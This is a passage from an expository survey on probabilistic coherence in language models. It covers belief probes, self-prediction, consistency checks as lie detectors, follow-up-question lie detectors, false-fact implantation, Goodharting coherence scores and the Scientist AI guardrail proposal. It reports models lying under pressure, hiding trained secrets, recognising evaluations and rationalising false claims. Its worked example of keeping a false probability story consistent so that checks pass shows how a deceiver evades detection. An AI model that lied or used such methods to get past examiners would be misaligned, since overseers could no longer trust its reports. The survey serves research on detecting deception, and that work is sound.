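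Finally, Betz and Richardson introduced a statement that contradicted something all of a model's authors had believed. Models that kept training on their own writing accepted the statement and adjusted related beliefs without becoming less coherent. When Betz and Richardson stopped the self-training, the new statement made the models' other beliefs highly inconsistent. Even the successful models were at best "noisy Bayesian agents". Their unconditional credences moved towards their earlier conditional ones, as conditionalization requires, but their conditional credences also shifted.

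Betz and Richardson conclude that such models can count as epistemic agents, which hold beliefs and revise them rationally. The result also complicates the claim that further training only changes a model from outside, because texts the models themselves produced helped bring their other beliefs into line with the new fact. Still, an artificial language about order is far simpler than the language a chatbot handles.

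### Beliefs decoded during games

Games make it easier to compare what a model reports with what its activations contain, because researchers know the hidden facts. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three games:

- In a repeated game, the model and an opponent each choose action A or B every round, and the model has to work out how the opponent plays.
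- In a version of poker with 20 cards, three players bet over up to three rounds, and each has one hidden card.
- In The Chameleon, four players give one-word clues about a secret word that one of them, the chameleon, doesn't know, and the others try to identify that player.

The probes learned to predict the hidden facts from the model's activations at the moment it chose its action. They were more accurate than the models' own reports in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where a cruder method replaced the trained probe. However, the probes had learned from many games with known answers, while the models had no such practice at reporting, so some of the probes' advantage may come from their training.

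To test updating, they used the same correlation between expected and observed updates as Imran and colleagues. In one prompt for the repeated game, the opponent is either a type that plays A with probability 0.28 or a type that plays it with probability 0.63. A model that thinks the types equally likely and sees the opponent play A should lower its probability for the first type from 0.5 to 0.28/(0.28 + 0.63) = 0.31. The "verbal" beliefs in this test were normalized token probabilities for the possible answers, not written percentages.

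Early in play, the decoded beliefs followed Bayes' theorem much more closely than the verbal ones. Both became less coherent as the games went on. For the decoded beliefs, the correlation fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the repeated game and by the third turn of the other two games. Llama's decoded updates in the repeated game were about the right size at first, then became too small.

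The shrinking updates may be due as much to what the probes read as to how the models reason. If a probe read the share of rounds in which the opponent had played A, each new action would change the reading less than the last. But in this game, a given action should change the log-odds by the same amount in every round. If the noise in the readings were constant, smaller updates would also lower the correlation. This would fit Li and colleagues' finding that models retain an answer but not how much evidence supports it.

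The models also had difficulty combining pieces of information. With the larger models, the probes identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time when the prompt stated how each type played. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type played differently in red and blue rounds.

Philosophers usually understand credences as states that, together with preferences, explain what someone does. By that standard, the decoded values are not clearly credences. In about 95% of the repeated games, a player who chose the best action according to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model did. The models also made poor use of their verbal beliefs. When Sobotka and colleagues altered the activations to imitate a belief in a different opponent strategy, the models' play moved towards what that belief should produce in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

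Sobotka and colleagues use "internal beliefs" to mean the most accurate information a linear probe can extract, and say these need not be beliefs in the philosophical sense. The gap between decoded and verbal beliefs appeared even in the repeated game, where the model had no reason to mislead the examiner, so such a gap alone isn't a sign of lying.

### Whether models can foresee their own changes of mind

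A model that answers "Suppose you learned that the bank had cut rates; how likely is a recession?" well could still answer "What probability would you give if you learned that the bank had cut rates?" badly, because the first question is about the economy and the second is about the model itself.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know what would change their predictions. In one task, a model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers collected its prediction for all 1,920 combinations, so they knew where its answer changed. They then asked the model to edit a case so that its prediction would have been the opposite, and tested the edited case in a new session. Two other tasks involved house prices and heart disease.

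When the prompt set no limit on the edits, the seven models nearly always succeeded, but they changed far more than they had to. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, yet overshot the nearest successful edit by 16% to 50% of the maximum possible distance. For house prices, it often chose the largest house in the dataset, from which a user would learn almost nothing about where its answer changes. When the models were asked for the smallest edit that would work, their average success rate on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest edit more than 32% of the time on any task.

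Chance and wording don't explain these failures. Mayne and colleagues repeated the income predictions with Llama 3.3 70B, using 50 versions of the prompt, and 91% of its failed edits failed under all 50. The arithmetic wasn't too hard for every model either, since o3 always picked the closest of four cases when tested on that alone.

Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning and found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answer. It often wrote as if another model were making the predictions. Telling it to predict its own answers step by step raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%. They suggest that standard training gives models no reason to learn how they would behave in another session. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the task involved yes-or-no predictions, so the results don't show how well current models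 can forecast their own probabilities.

A model can be wrong about its own future answer without contradicting itself about the world. Suppose it gives a recession a probability of 0.50 when asked to suppose a cut, and also 0.50 after hearing of one, but predicts that it would say 0.60. Its answers about the economy are consistent. The wrong prediction is a failure of self-knowledge, and a false belief about oneself can still be coherent.

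The reflection principle would connect the two kinds of answer. If the model were certain that it would give a recession a probability of 0.60 after a cut, and trusted that later answer, it should already give a recession 0.60 supposing a cut. Its answer of 0.50 would then conflict with its prediction.

An examiner can separate these cases by asking for the self-prediction as well, in its own session:

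| Supposing a cut | Predicted answer after the news | Actual answer after the news | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Self-knowledge only |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Updating, which the model foresees |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Updating, which the model doesn't foresee |

The last two rows count against the model's updating only if the conditions for conditionalization hold. The examiner should ask how likely a recession is, rather than how the model would answer a question about one, so that the main test doesn't also measure self-knowledge.

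## Whether inconsistency can reveal deception

Fluri and colleagues suggested that consistency checks might expose a lying model. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A deceptive model states a probability that differs from the credence it holds.
2. Its answers to related questions, including conditional ones, still depend on the credence it holds.
3. Changing every related answer to match the false one is difficult.
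4. The false answer will therefore conflict with some of the others, and an examiner who asks enough questions will find the conflict.

Suppose a company uses the forecasting model to sell insurance against recessions, which gives the model a reason to exaggerate the risk. Its credence in a recession is 0.32, but it tells a customer 0.45. If it answers the questions about a rate cut honestly, those answers still imply 0.32, so the lie produces a residual of 13 percentage points.

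No published study seems to have put counterfactual-update questions to models known to deceive. Researchers have tested parts of the argument with other kinds of questions, and their results give little reason to think that consistent lying is hard for a model.

### Whether the model believes something else

A false answer is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. To find such cases, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, asked 30 models about the same facts with and without pressure to lie. Each of the 1,500 cases concerned a fact that anyone can look up, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gave the model a reason to misstate the fact. The researchers also asked a neutral question about it three times and, for yes-or-no facts, added two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agreed with each other but contradicted the answer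 under pressure, they counted the latter as a lie.

Of the ten models with listed rates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 27% of cases, and Grok 2 most often, in 63%. Models trained with more computing power knew more of the facts but tended to lie more often. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its replies matched their classification in 83.6% of the clear cases. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

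The results support the idea that a model can say one thing and believe another, at least under pressure. But the method assumes that the neutral answers are honest. A model that lied about a subject in every setting would look honest but mistaken. If a model's neutral answers conflict with each other, Ren and colleagues conclude that it has no belief about the matter and so can't have lied about it.

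Some models seem to persuade themselves that a false claim is true before they state it. *Trilemma* (2026) examined 20 AI agents that acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false and then sent it anyway. Eighteen of them argued the doubt away first, and 12 of these came to treat the claim as true. If the reasoning of those 12 reflects what they believed, follow-up questions in the same conversation would not expose an inconsistency, because the agents would have no hidden belief that contradicts the claim. Questions in a new session may work better, because the model hasn't yet persuaded itself.

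A false answer can also come from chance. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave two open models a factual record, asked a yes-or-no question about it, and measured the probability of each answer before the software picked one. The software sometimes picked the false answer even when the model gave the true one a higher probability. When the software could pick the false answer at all, it did so about one time in five.

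### Whether the hidden belief shows in other answers

The best evidence that inconsistency can reveal deception comes from models trained to keep a secret. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained versions of two Qwen models to believe that the user was a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing when asked. They then gave these models tasks that depend on the user's gender but don't ask about it. In one example, the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, and the French for "I went" is spelled differently for men and women. The model uses the feminine form, although it tells the same user that it has no information about their gender.

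On tasks unlike those in training, the older Qwen model acted on the hidden belief 60% of the time and the newer one 78%. These figures include cases where the belief appeared only in the model's private reasoning, so an examiner who sees only the final answers would notice it less often. The models were also trained on examples that used the belief wherever it was relevant, so a model that learned to deceive in some other way might hide its beliefs more carefully.

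Actions can reveal information in a similar way. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a test that needs only a model's stated probabilities, its actions and the outcomes. Suppose a model assigns each of 200 loan applicants a 0.30 probability of default but approves only half of them. If the applicants it rejected default more often than those it approved, its decisions used information that the stated probabilities left out. The model may be hiding that information, or it may be bad at expressing it as a probability.

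Experiments with false facts show that a model's answers to related questions don't have to follow from what it believes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). In one method, they put a persuasive description of the false claim in the prompt, and in another, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that took the claim for granted. They then asked about the claim's consequences without mentioning the claim. For the cake claim, they asked about safety rules in commercial kitchens and the cost of maintaining a bakery's equipment.

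Both methods changed the answers to these indirect questions, except when the claim was obviously false. But models that had learned a claim from documents usually defended it through four rounds of debate with another model, while models that had only read it in the prompt often gave it up. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompted models never really believed the claims. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept whatever facts appeared in a marked part of the prompt, but the models still gave up those beliefs after repeated objections.

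If Slocum and colleagues are right, the prompted models answered questions several steps removed from a claim as though it were true, without believing it. A model trying to deceive would need the same skill. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompt supplied the false story and the models weren't trying to fool anyone, but it suggests that challenging a model on its answers may reveal more than checking whether they are consistent.

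### Whether a consistent lie is difficult

In the insurance example, the deceiver can avoid the mismatch by imagining a forecaster who really believes 0.45 and giving that forecaster's answers:

| Question | What the model believes | The false story |
|---|---|---|
| A recession | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| A cut | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| A recession supposing a cut | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| A recession supposing no cut | 0.20 | 0.30 |

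The false column comes from Bayes' theorem. The deceiver keeps its honest probabilities of a cut with a recession (0.625) and without one (0.294), but starts from a recession probability of 0.45 instead of 0.32. Its answers then satisfy the law of total probability, apart from rounding, and would satisfy any other check based on the same false table. They are no harder to calculate than the honest answers.

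Separate sessions make the lie harder to maintain. The deceiver has to give 0.45 each time without seeing its earlier answers, and if it exaggerates to 0.45 in one session and 0.38 in another, its answers will conflict. Asking for more detail also makes lying harder. In *PICon* (2026), a method for interrogating models that play a made-up person, the questioner asks for an employer, then a job title, a manager's name, the location of the office and the route to work. But a model with fixed weights that has the same motive in each session may well exaggerate by the same amount.

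Models also stand by their lies without being told to. In *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan et al., 2023), GPT-3.5 reaffirmed a lie in more than 80% of cases when asked follow-up questions about it. There is some evidence that lying takes models more internal effort. *Rift* (2026) reports that a measure calculated from models' activations was higher when they lied than when they told the truth, and higher again when the prompt told them to hide the lie. That prompt was also longer, which could explain the second increase.

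A model could even tell a consistent false story without a plan to deceive. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe an "evaluation simulator", a system that gives whichever answer its evaluator would believe. They prove that if the evaluator would make mistakes outside training, training based only on a system's behaviour can't rule out producing such a simulator, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the problem with a camera that guards a diamond. If thieves take the diamond and hack the camera to show it still in place, a system that simulates a human viewer will report that the diamond is safe.

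Conditional questions don't help in that case. Suppose the simulator gives a hacked camera a probability of 0.01, and gives the diamond a 0.10 chance of being safe supposing a hack and 0.99 supposing none. These answers imply

0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98

and the simulator also says 0.98 when asked directly. All its answers come from the viewer's picture of the room, so they are as coherent as the viewer would be.

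A deceiver can also pass by being honest during the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models can often recognise an evaluation. A long series of questions beginning "suppose you learned" would be easy to recognise. It is less clear how much this changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are in a test. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

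### Lie detectors that ask follow-up questions

The lie detector that Pacchiardi and colleagues built in 2023 also relies on follow-up questions, but it doesn't look for contradictions. After a statement that might be a lie, they asked 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, each in its own copy of the conversation. Some were about lying, such as "Does it sometimes feel good to lie?", some were about simple facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and some had no sensible answer. A statistical classifier learned from GPT-3.5's replies which patterns of answers tended to follow a lie.

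The measure of success was the AUC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Type of lie | AUC |
|---|---|
| Lies on instruction, about new subjects | above 0.99 |
| Lies on instruction, limited to one subject | 0.98 |
| Lies told to achieve a goal in role-played scenarios, such as a sale | 0.76 |
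| Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

The detector worked best on lies similar to those it was trained on. Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the words themselves raised the last figure to 0.74. The detector's score also closely tracked how likely the model was to lie again, so it may detect a general readiness to lie more than a particular hidden belief. That would make it less useful for catching a model that lies about one thing and is otherwise honest.

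Cooney and colleagues tested an updated version in 2026, along with three other detectors. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly. When a prompt told models to lie, the follow-up questions scored a median of 0.85. On 13 models trained to lie, including those that hid the user's gender, the score fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. Two detectors that read the models' activations fell from 0.85 to 0.52 and from 0.81 to 0.65. Another model that read the private reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm that the models were lying.

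The follow-up questions also did badly when the model was prompted, rather than trained, to hide the user's gender, so training was not the only cause of the drop. This kind of secret seems to be harder to detect than a wrong answer to a trivia question. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other evidence.

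### How much a failed check should count

Even if deceivers do fail consistency checks more often, most of the models that fail may be honest. The rates in the following example are invented. Imagine 10,000 models, of which 100, or 1%, deceive. Suppose 60% of the deceivers fail a given check, and so do 40% of the honest models. A failure rate of 40% is realistic, judging by o1-mini's results on Paleka and colleagues' checks. In this example, 60 deceivers and 3,960 honest models fail, so the probability that a model that fails is a deceiver is

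60 / (60 + 3,960) = 0.015

or 1.5%, up from 1%.

More failures add more evidence. If the checks are independent, each failure multiplies the odds of deception by 0.60/0.40 = 1.5:

| Failures in a row | Probability of deception |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 7.1% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 12 | 57% |

But a deceiver would fail 12 checks in a row only about 0.2% of the time, and each check it passes divides the odds of deception by 1.5. After ten checks, a typical deceiver has failed six and passed four, which puts the probability of deception at only 2.2%. It would need about 60 checks, on average, to build up 12 more failures than passes.

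Failures that share a cause are much weaker evidence of deception. Suppose one model in five, honest or not, misreads the phrase "suppose you learned" and fails every check that uses it. To keep the overall failure rates at 60% for deceivers and 40% for honest models, the remaining deceivers must fail half their checks and the remaining honest models a quarter. The probability of deception after one failure is still 1.5%. After five in a row it is 1.1%, compared with 7.1% for independent checks, because a model that fails everything has most likely misread the wording. An examiner therefore learns more from checks that differ in wording, subject and equation than from many versions of the same one.

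A result that honest models rarely produce would be better evidence. If 60% of deceptive models showed some pattern but only 2% of honest models did, seeing it once would raise the probability of deception from 1% to 23%.

### Patterns that would point to deception

Four patterns would be hard to explain as confusion, especially if they occurred together:

- The mismatches appear only on subjects where the model has a motive to mislead. General confusion should also affect equally difficult subjects where it has none.
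- They all point in the direction that suits the motive. In the insurance example, the direct answer would be too high every time.
- They remain when the examiner rewords the questions, which makes wording noise an unlikely cause.
- They disappear when the examiner removes the motive but leaves the questions as hard as before.

Nobody seems to have tested all four together, or any of them with counterfactual-update questions. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*. They gave 16 models lists of who could contact whom and asked whether the first person in a chain could reach the last. Some chains were missing one link, so the right answer was no. They then asked a shorter question that depended on the same missing link. If a model got the long question wrong and the short one right, they counted this as a sign that it had answered the long one wrongly despite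 knowing the link was missing.

Wu and colleagues also measured the direction of each model's errors by comparing its accuracy on complete and broken chains. Most models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, tended to claim connections that didn't exist, while o3-mini tended to deny real ones. These tendencies held across chains of different lengths. The researchers reworded the questions and asked them in reverse, so a preference for the word "yes" can't explain the result. Inconsistency and directional bias tended to rise together as the chains got longer, which the researchers interpret as evidence of deception.

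Confusion could produce the same results. Suppose a model loses its place in half of the long chains and then assumes those chains are complete. It will be right about every complete chain and wrong about half of the broken ones, all in the same direction. It will also answer most of the short questions correctly, so it will appear to contradict what it knows. As the chains get longer, it will lose its place more often, and both scores will rise. Shkolnikov adds that a correct answer to the easier question doesn't show what the model believed when it answered the harder one.

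To give GPT-4o and a small Gemma model a motive to lie, Wu and colleagues told them that the user had a strong intuition that a path existed. Both models became more likely to claim a connection, but the rate at which they contradicted themselves changed only slightly. If the contradictions had been lies to please the user, they should have become more common.

Shkolnikov tested more directly whether concealment depends on having someone to mislead. In his simulation, a trading system profits from a secret tip and later has to say whether it had inside information. In some versions, the manager who reads the answer already knows about the tip. When the manager didn't know, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher in one model and 13 points higher in the other. One would expect this change from deception, but the prompt supplied the role and the situation, so the result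 doesn't show that the models had a deceptive aim of their own.

However, the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 and 25 points with positively phrased questions, but only 8 points and 1 point with negatively phrased ones. An examiner who dismissed every mismatch that changed with the wording could therefore miss real concealment. It would be safer to treat stability across wordings as one piece of evidence than as a requirement.

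No comparable experiment shows whether mismatches are limited to subjects where a model has a motive to deceive. Anyone who ran one would first need to rule out ignorance as the cause of a mismatch. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this by first checking that an agent can work out what a customer is entitled to, then starting the conversation in which it has an incentive to lie.

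### An experiment with models known to lie

The models that hide the user's gender would be good first subjects for counterfactual-update questions, because researchers already have evidence of what these models believe. An examiner could ask how likely the user is to be taller than 1.75 metres, then ask again supposing that the user is a woman, and again supposing that the user is a man. In another session, the examiner would ask how likely the user is to be a woman.

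Suppose a model that secretly believes the user is a woman gives these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| The user is a woman | 0.50 |
| Taller than 1.75 metres, supposing a woman | 0.10 |
| Taller than 1.75 metres, supposing a man | 0.60 |
| Taller than 1.75 metres | 0.10 |

These invented figures show what a hidden belief would look like. The first three answers imply 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.35, but the direct answer of 0.10 makes sense only if the user is almost certainly a woman, so the residual would also reveal what the model was hiding. If the model answered 0.35 instead, it would pass, and the examiner would know that it could keep a related answer consistent with its denial.

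Testing the original Qwen model, which lacks the secret, would show how much of the residual comes from ordinary incoherence. The examiner could also ask the trained model similar questions about the user's age, which it has no reason to hide. Ordinary incoherence would not easily explain a residual that appeared only in the trained model, only for questions related to gender, and always in the direction of the hidden belief.

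Even a clear success would show only that the questions can catch a model that lies without trying to be consistent, because Cooney and colleagues trained these models to deny the belief when asked about it and to use it everywhere else. To find out whether the questions can catch a more careful liar, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with models that have an incentive to keep their other answers consistent with the denial.

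## Training and verifying coherence

A developer who can score a model's incoherence can also try to reduce the score. Paleka and colleagues did this without changing the model itself. They built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that corrects an ordinary forecaster's answers before the user sees them. When a user asks a question, the program works in three steps:

1. It writes one or more related questions, such as the negation.
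2. It gets a separate forecast for each question from the ordinary forecaster.
3. It works out the coherent prices to which an arbitrageur would move these forecasts, and returns the new price for the user's question.

Suppose the forecaster gives a recession a probability of 0.45 and no recession 0.65. The second answer implies 0.35 for a recession. The arbitrageur's price is halfway between 0.45 and 0.35 in log-odds, so the program answers 0.40. The calculation uses no new information about the economy, and the result would be the same whichever forecast was more accurate.

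The corrected answers can still violate the rule that the program applies. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster that gives a question 0.50, a paraphrase of it 0.60, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.70. For the first question, the program combines 0.50 and 0.60 and answers about 0.55. For the second, it combines 0.60 and 0.70 and answers about 0.65, so the two answers still differ by about 0.10. Negation causes less trouble because negating a question twice leads back to the original, so the program combines the same two forecasts whether the user asks the question or its negation.

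Paleka and colleagues tested the program on GPT-4o-mini and applied it to its own output up to four times in a row. With two questions per check, four rounds take 16 forecasts for a single answer. The program reduced violations of the rules it applied, and more rounds reduced them further. Violations fell most for negation and least for the law of total probability. But it didn't reliably reduce violations of other rules or make the forecasts more accurate.

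Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, found a similar limit when replacing a small model's answers with the nearest coherent ones. Accuracy rose from 53% to 61% on pairs of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50% to 47% on pairs of two wordings of the same statement.

### When the score becomes the target

Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on a consistency score could "Goodhart" it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Their product-rule score tracked accuracy closely across forecasters not trained on it. A forecaster with a better picture of the world would probably forecast better and contradict itself less. But training on the score rewards anything that lowers it, whether or not the model's picture of the world improves.

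The interest-rate case shows how many ways there are to lower it:

| Question | Original answers | Correct the direct answer | Make the smallest change | Ignore the supposition | Always say 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cut | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| A recession supposing a cut | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| A recession supposing no cut | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
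| A recession | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

All four revisions satisfy the law of total probability, apart from rounding. If the original conditional answers were right, only the first revision fixes the error. The "smallest change" column minimizes the sum of squared changes, which spreads the correction over all four answers, including the three that needed none. The model in the next column has stopped reacting to news of a rate cut, yet it passes a test meant to measure that reaction.

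Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing the checks at random from many types, or having a second model look for checks that the first will fail. Either method would make tricks that work on only a few checks less useful. But the model could still become coherent and wrong, and the same training might give a deceptive model practice in keeping a false story consistent. To keep the score meaningful, an examiner therefore has to hold back some types of check from training and also test accuracy on questions with known answers.

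### Training on bets and on known answers

Andrews proposes a single penalty that covers every rule. During training, a developer would ask the model for the probabilities of a list of related events and penalize it by the profit a bettor could guarantee against its answers with a $1 stake. This profit is zero exactly when the answers are coherent. The list can include several wordings of the same event, so that the model is also penalized for giving them different probabilities.

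Andrews would extend the idea from probabilities to choices. The developer would give the model a budget and a list of securities, each paying out in one possible future, then repeat this at different prices. The penalty would be zero only if a single set of probabilities and a single way of valuing money could explain all the purchases. Andrews reports no training experiments. He recommends using such penalties alongside other training signals because a coherent model's beliefs and goals could still be terrible.

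Dragonevskiy has tried a narrower version of the betting penalty, motivated by a theorem about models that learn only to predict text. Suppose one author asserts a claim, another denies it, and each wrote half of the training text. The first author is 60% likely to be writing when a question is in their own style, and 40% likely when it is in the second author's style. A perfect predictor of this text will therefore give the claim a probability of 0.60 in the first style and 0.40 in the second. Someone who sells a bet on the claim at the first price and buys it at the second makes a guaranteed profit of $0.20, and training on more text of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

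In the experiments, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to answer yes-or-no questions about real-world facts. Training also penalized some versions whenever their probabilities for a statement and its negation didn't sum to 1, or when two question formats led to different probabilities. The table gives the arbitrageur's profit per $1 staked on new questions, as a median for negation and a mean for formats. The last column shows accuracy on questions that require a chain of comparisons.

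| Training | Runs | Profit, negation | Profit, two formats | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 10 | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts and betting penalty | 4 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts, betting penalty and accuracy score | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

The penalty nearly eliminated the negation profit, but two of the four runs in the second row collapsed. Dragonevskiy found that a collapsed model either gave everything a probability of 0.50 or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth. For the third row, Dragonevskiy added a Brier score on those statements in the bets whose truth was known, and eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability.

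The penalty and the accuracy score had different effects. Without the penalty, the accuracy score cut the negation profit to 0.118 but left the profit between formats at 0.137, no better than training on facts only. The penalty also helped with a rule it didn't cover, about chains such as "A is older than B, and B is older than C". In the four-run experiment, it had no clear effect on statements joined by "and". A small neural network that had to find the profitable bets among decoys learned to put about 75% of its budget on them, and the model it trained became about as coherent as with the exact penalty. This gives some support to using a second model to look for inconsistencies.

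With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one run in four collapsed, although a few later runs with other settings did not. Dragonevskiy also noticed that before any training, this model seemed almost coherent within each format but gave nearly all its answers close to 0 or 1. Some of its apparent coherence therefore came from extreme confidence. None of the training used conditional questions, so it is unknown whether a betting penalty would teach a model to work out what follows from a supposition.

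*From Drift to Coherence* trains a model so that its drifting probabilities at the start of a list of answers match the more settled ones that come later. The researchers generated several lists per question, averaged the model's probabilities at an earlier and a later position, and trained the model to bring the earlier average closer to the later one. They held the later average fixed during each training step so that it wouldn't move towards the earlier one.

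The training greatly reduced drift in Llama 3.1 8B, including on two question sets not used in training. When the list started with five independent answers, the trained model's accuracy stayed within about one point of what the original model achieved when asked directly. The effect on calibration was mixed. On commonsense questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.107 to 0.067 with five starting answers, but was 0.114 with one. On a set of academic questions with five starting answers, the gap was larger for the trained model (0.157) than for the untrained one (0.128). The researchers note that their method stabilizes a model's beliefs whether or not those beliefs are correct.

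### The Scientist AI proposal

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes coherence part of a larger safety case for the predictor at the centre of Scientist AI, LawZero's proposed system. Developers would train the predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by conditionalizing on the whole training dataset. A predictor that answered 0.50 to everything would do badly by this standard, because the data make many statements much more or less likely than that.

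The dataset would separate what people say from what is true. It would record a newspaper's forecast of a recession as "this newspaper said that a recession is coming", which is true even if the forecast is wrong. The predictor would have to treat "a recession is coming" as one possible explanation for the article and estimate how likely it is. Bengio and colleagues expect this to discourage the predictor from imitating people, including their lies and goals.

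The predictor could answer a question directly with a probability, or it could use a component called the Explainer, which proposes relevant statements, such as "the bank will cut rates" for a question about a recession. The predictor would then estimate the probability of each statement, and of a recession if the statement is true or false, and average the results. In the interest-rate case, the direct answer is 0.45 and the average over explanations is 0.32. A predictor that matched the posterior would give the same figure both ways. Training would penalize inconsistencies among the probabilities in an explanation.

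Other software would use the predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer or taking an action, the software would ask how likely that step was to cause particular harms, and hold it back if the risk was too high. The danger is a predictor that underestimates these risks and so lets a harmful plan through. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce one:

1. The harms they consider require many coordinated underestimates, or very large ones.
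2. Among predictors that fit the training target equally well, only a tiny share make errors in such a pattern.
3. Training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so it has no direct reason to favour that tiny share.

The third step rules out some common training methods. If a published recession forecast makes companies cut spending, a predictor rewarded for accuracy in the real world could score well by causing the recession it predicts. Scientist AI would instead train on a fixed dataset, and its developers couldn't choose between versions based on their performance after release.

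The argument leads to a bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. If C were a million instead, the bound would be 1, which holds for any probability.

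Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small, but they don't measure either in a real system. The risk depends heavily on whether errors are independent. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the guardrail misses 20 warnings, and a predictor has a 10% chance of missing each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing all 20 is one in 10²⁰. If a single misconception would cause all 20 errors, the chance could be as high as one in ten. Shared causes are plausible because the same neural network would give all the answers.

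The proposal also rests on assumptions about the data and the predictor:

- Developers can separate claims from facts reliably. Bengio and colleagues list what this step must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it.
- The predictor can judge factual statements in fields where nearly all the data consist of what people have said.
- Training has enough computing power to bring the predictor close to the posterior.
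- Nobody has chosen the data or the starting probabilities to steer the predictor towards harm, and the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers.

The safety case doesn't cover misuse, errors caused by too little data or computing power, or the safety of agents that developers build around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues accept that the predictor might contain knowledge it can't express in words, which its explanations would then omit. A hidden goal could in principle produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues reply that these distortions would move the predictor away from the posterior, which training penalizes. The protection against a coherent but deceptive predictor therefore comes from fitting the data and from the rarity argument, not from coherence alone.

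### Why small checks are not enough

A predictor of this kind could answer far more questions than anyone could ask. *How to Verify Consistency of Probabilistic Claims* (2026) examines the resulting problem of whether someone can verify in polynomial time that a predictor's answers to many conditional questions are consistent. Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, rather than, for example, doubling with every added question. The motivation is AI safety proposals that depend on honest probabilistic predictions.

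Checking the answers in small groups can miss a conflict, as with the three election candidates, even when conditional questions are added. Suppose a model gives each of three central banks a 0.50 chance of cutting rates. When asked to suppose that any one of them cuts, it gives each of the others a 0.20 chance. The answers about any two banks are coherent and imply a 0.80 chance that the two make different decisions. The expected number of pairs that differ is therefore 3 × 0.80 = 2.4. But each bank either cuts or doesn't, so at least two of the three must make the same decision. At most two pairs can therefore differ, so no probability distribution agrees with all the answers.

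*Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a true-or-false version of this example, in which A differs from B, B from C, and C from A. The paper studies an examiner who can only ask a language model whether a given set of statements is consistent, and reports that checking a whole collection takes exponentially many queries in the worst case. Thirty statements, for example, form 435 pairs but more than a billion subsets.

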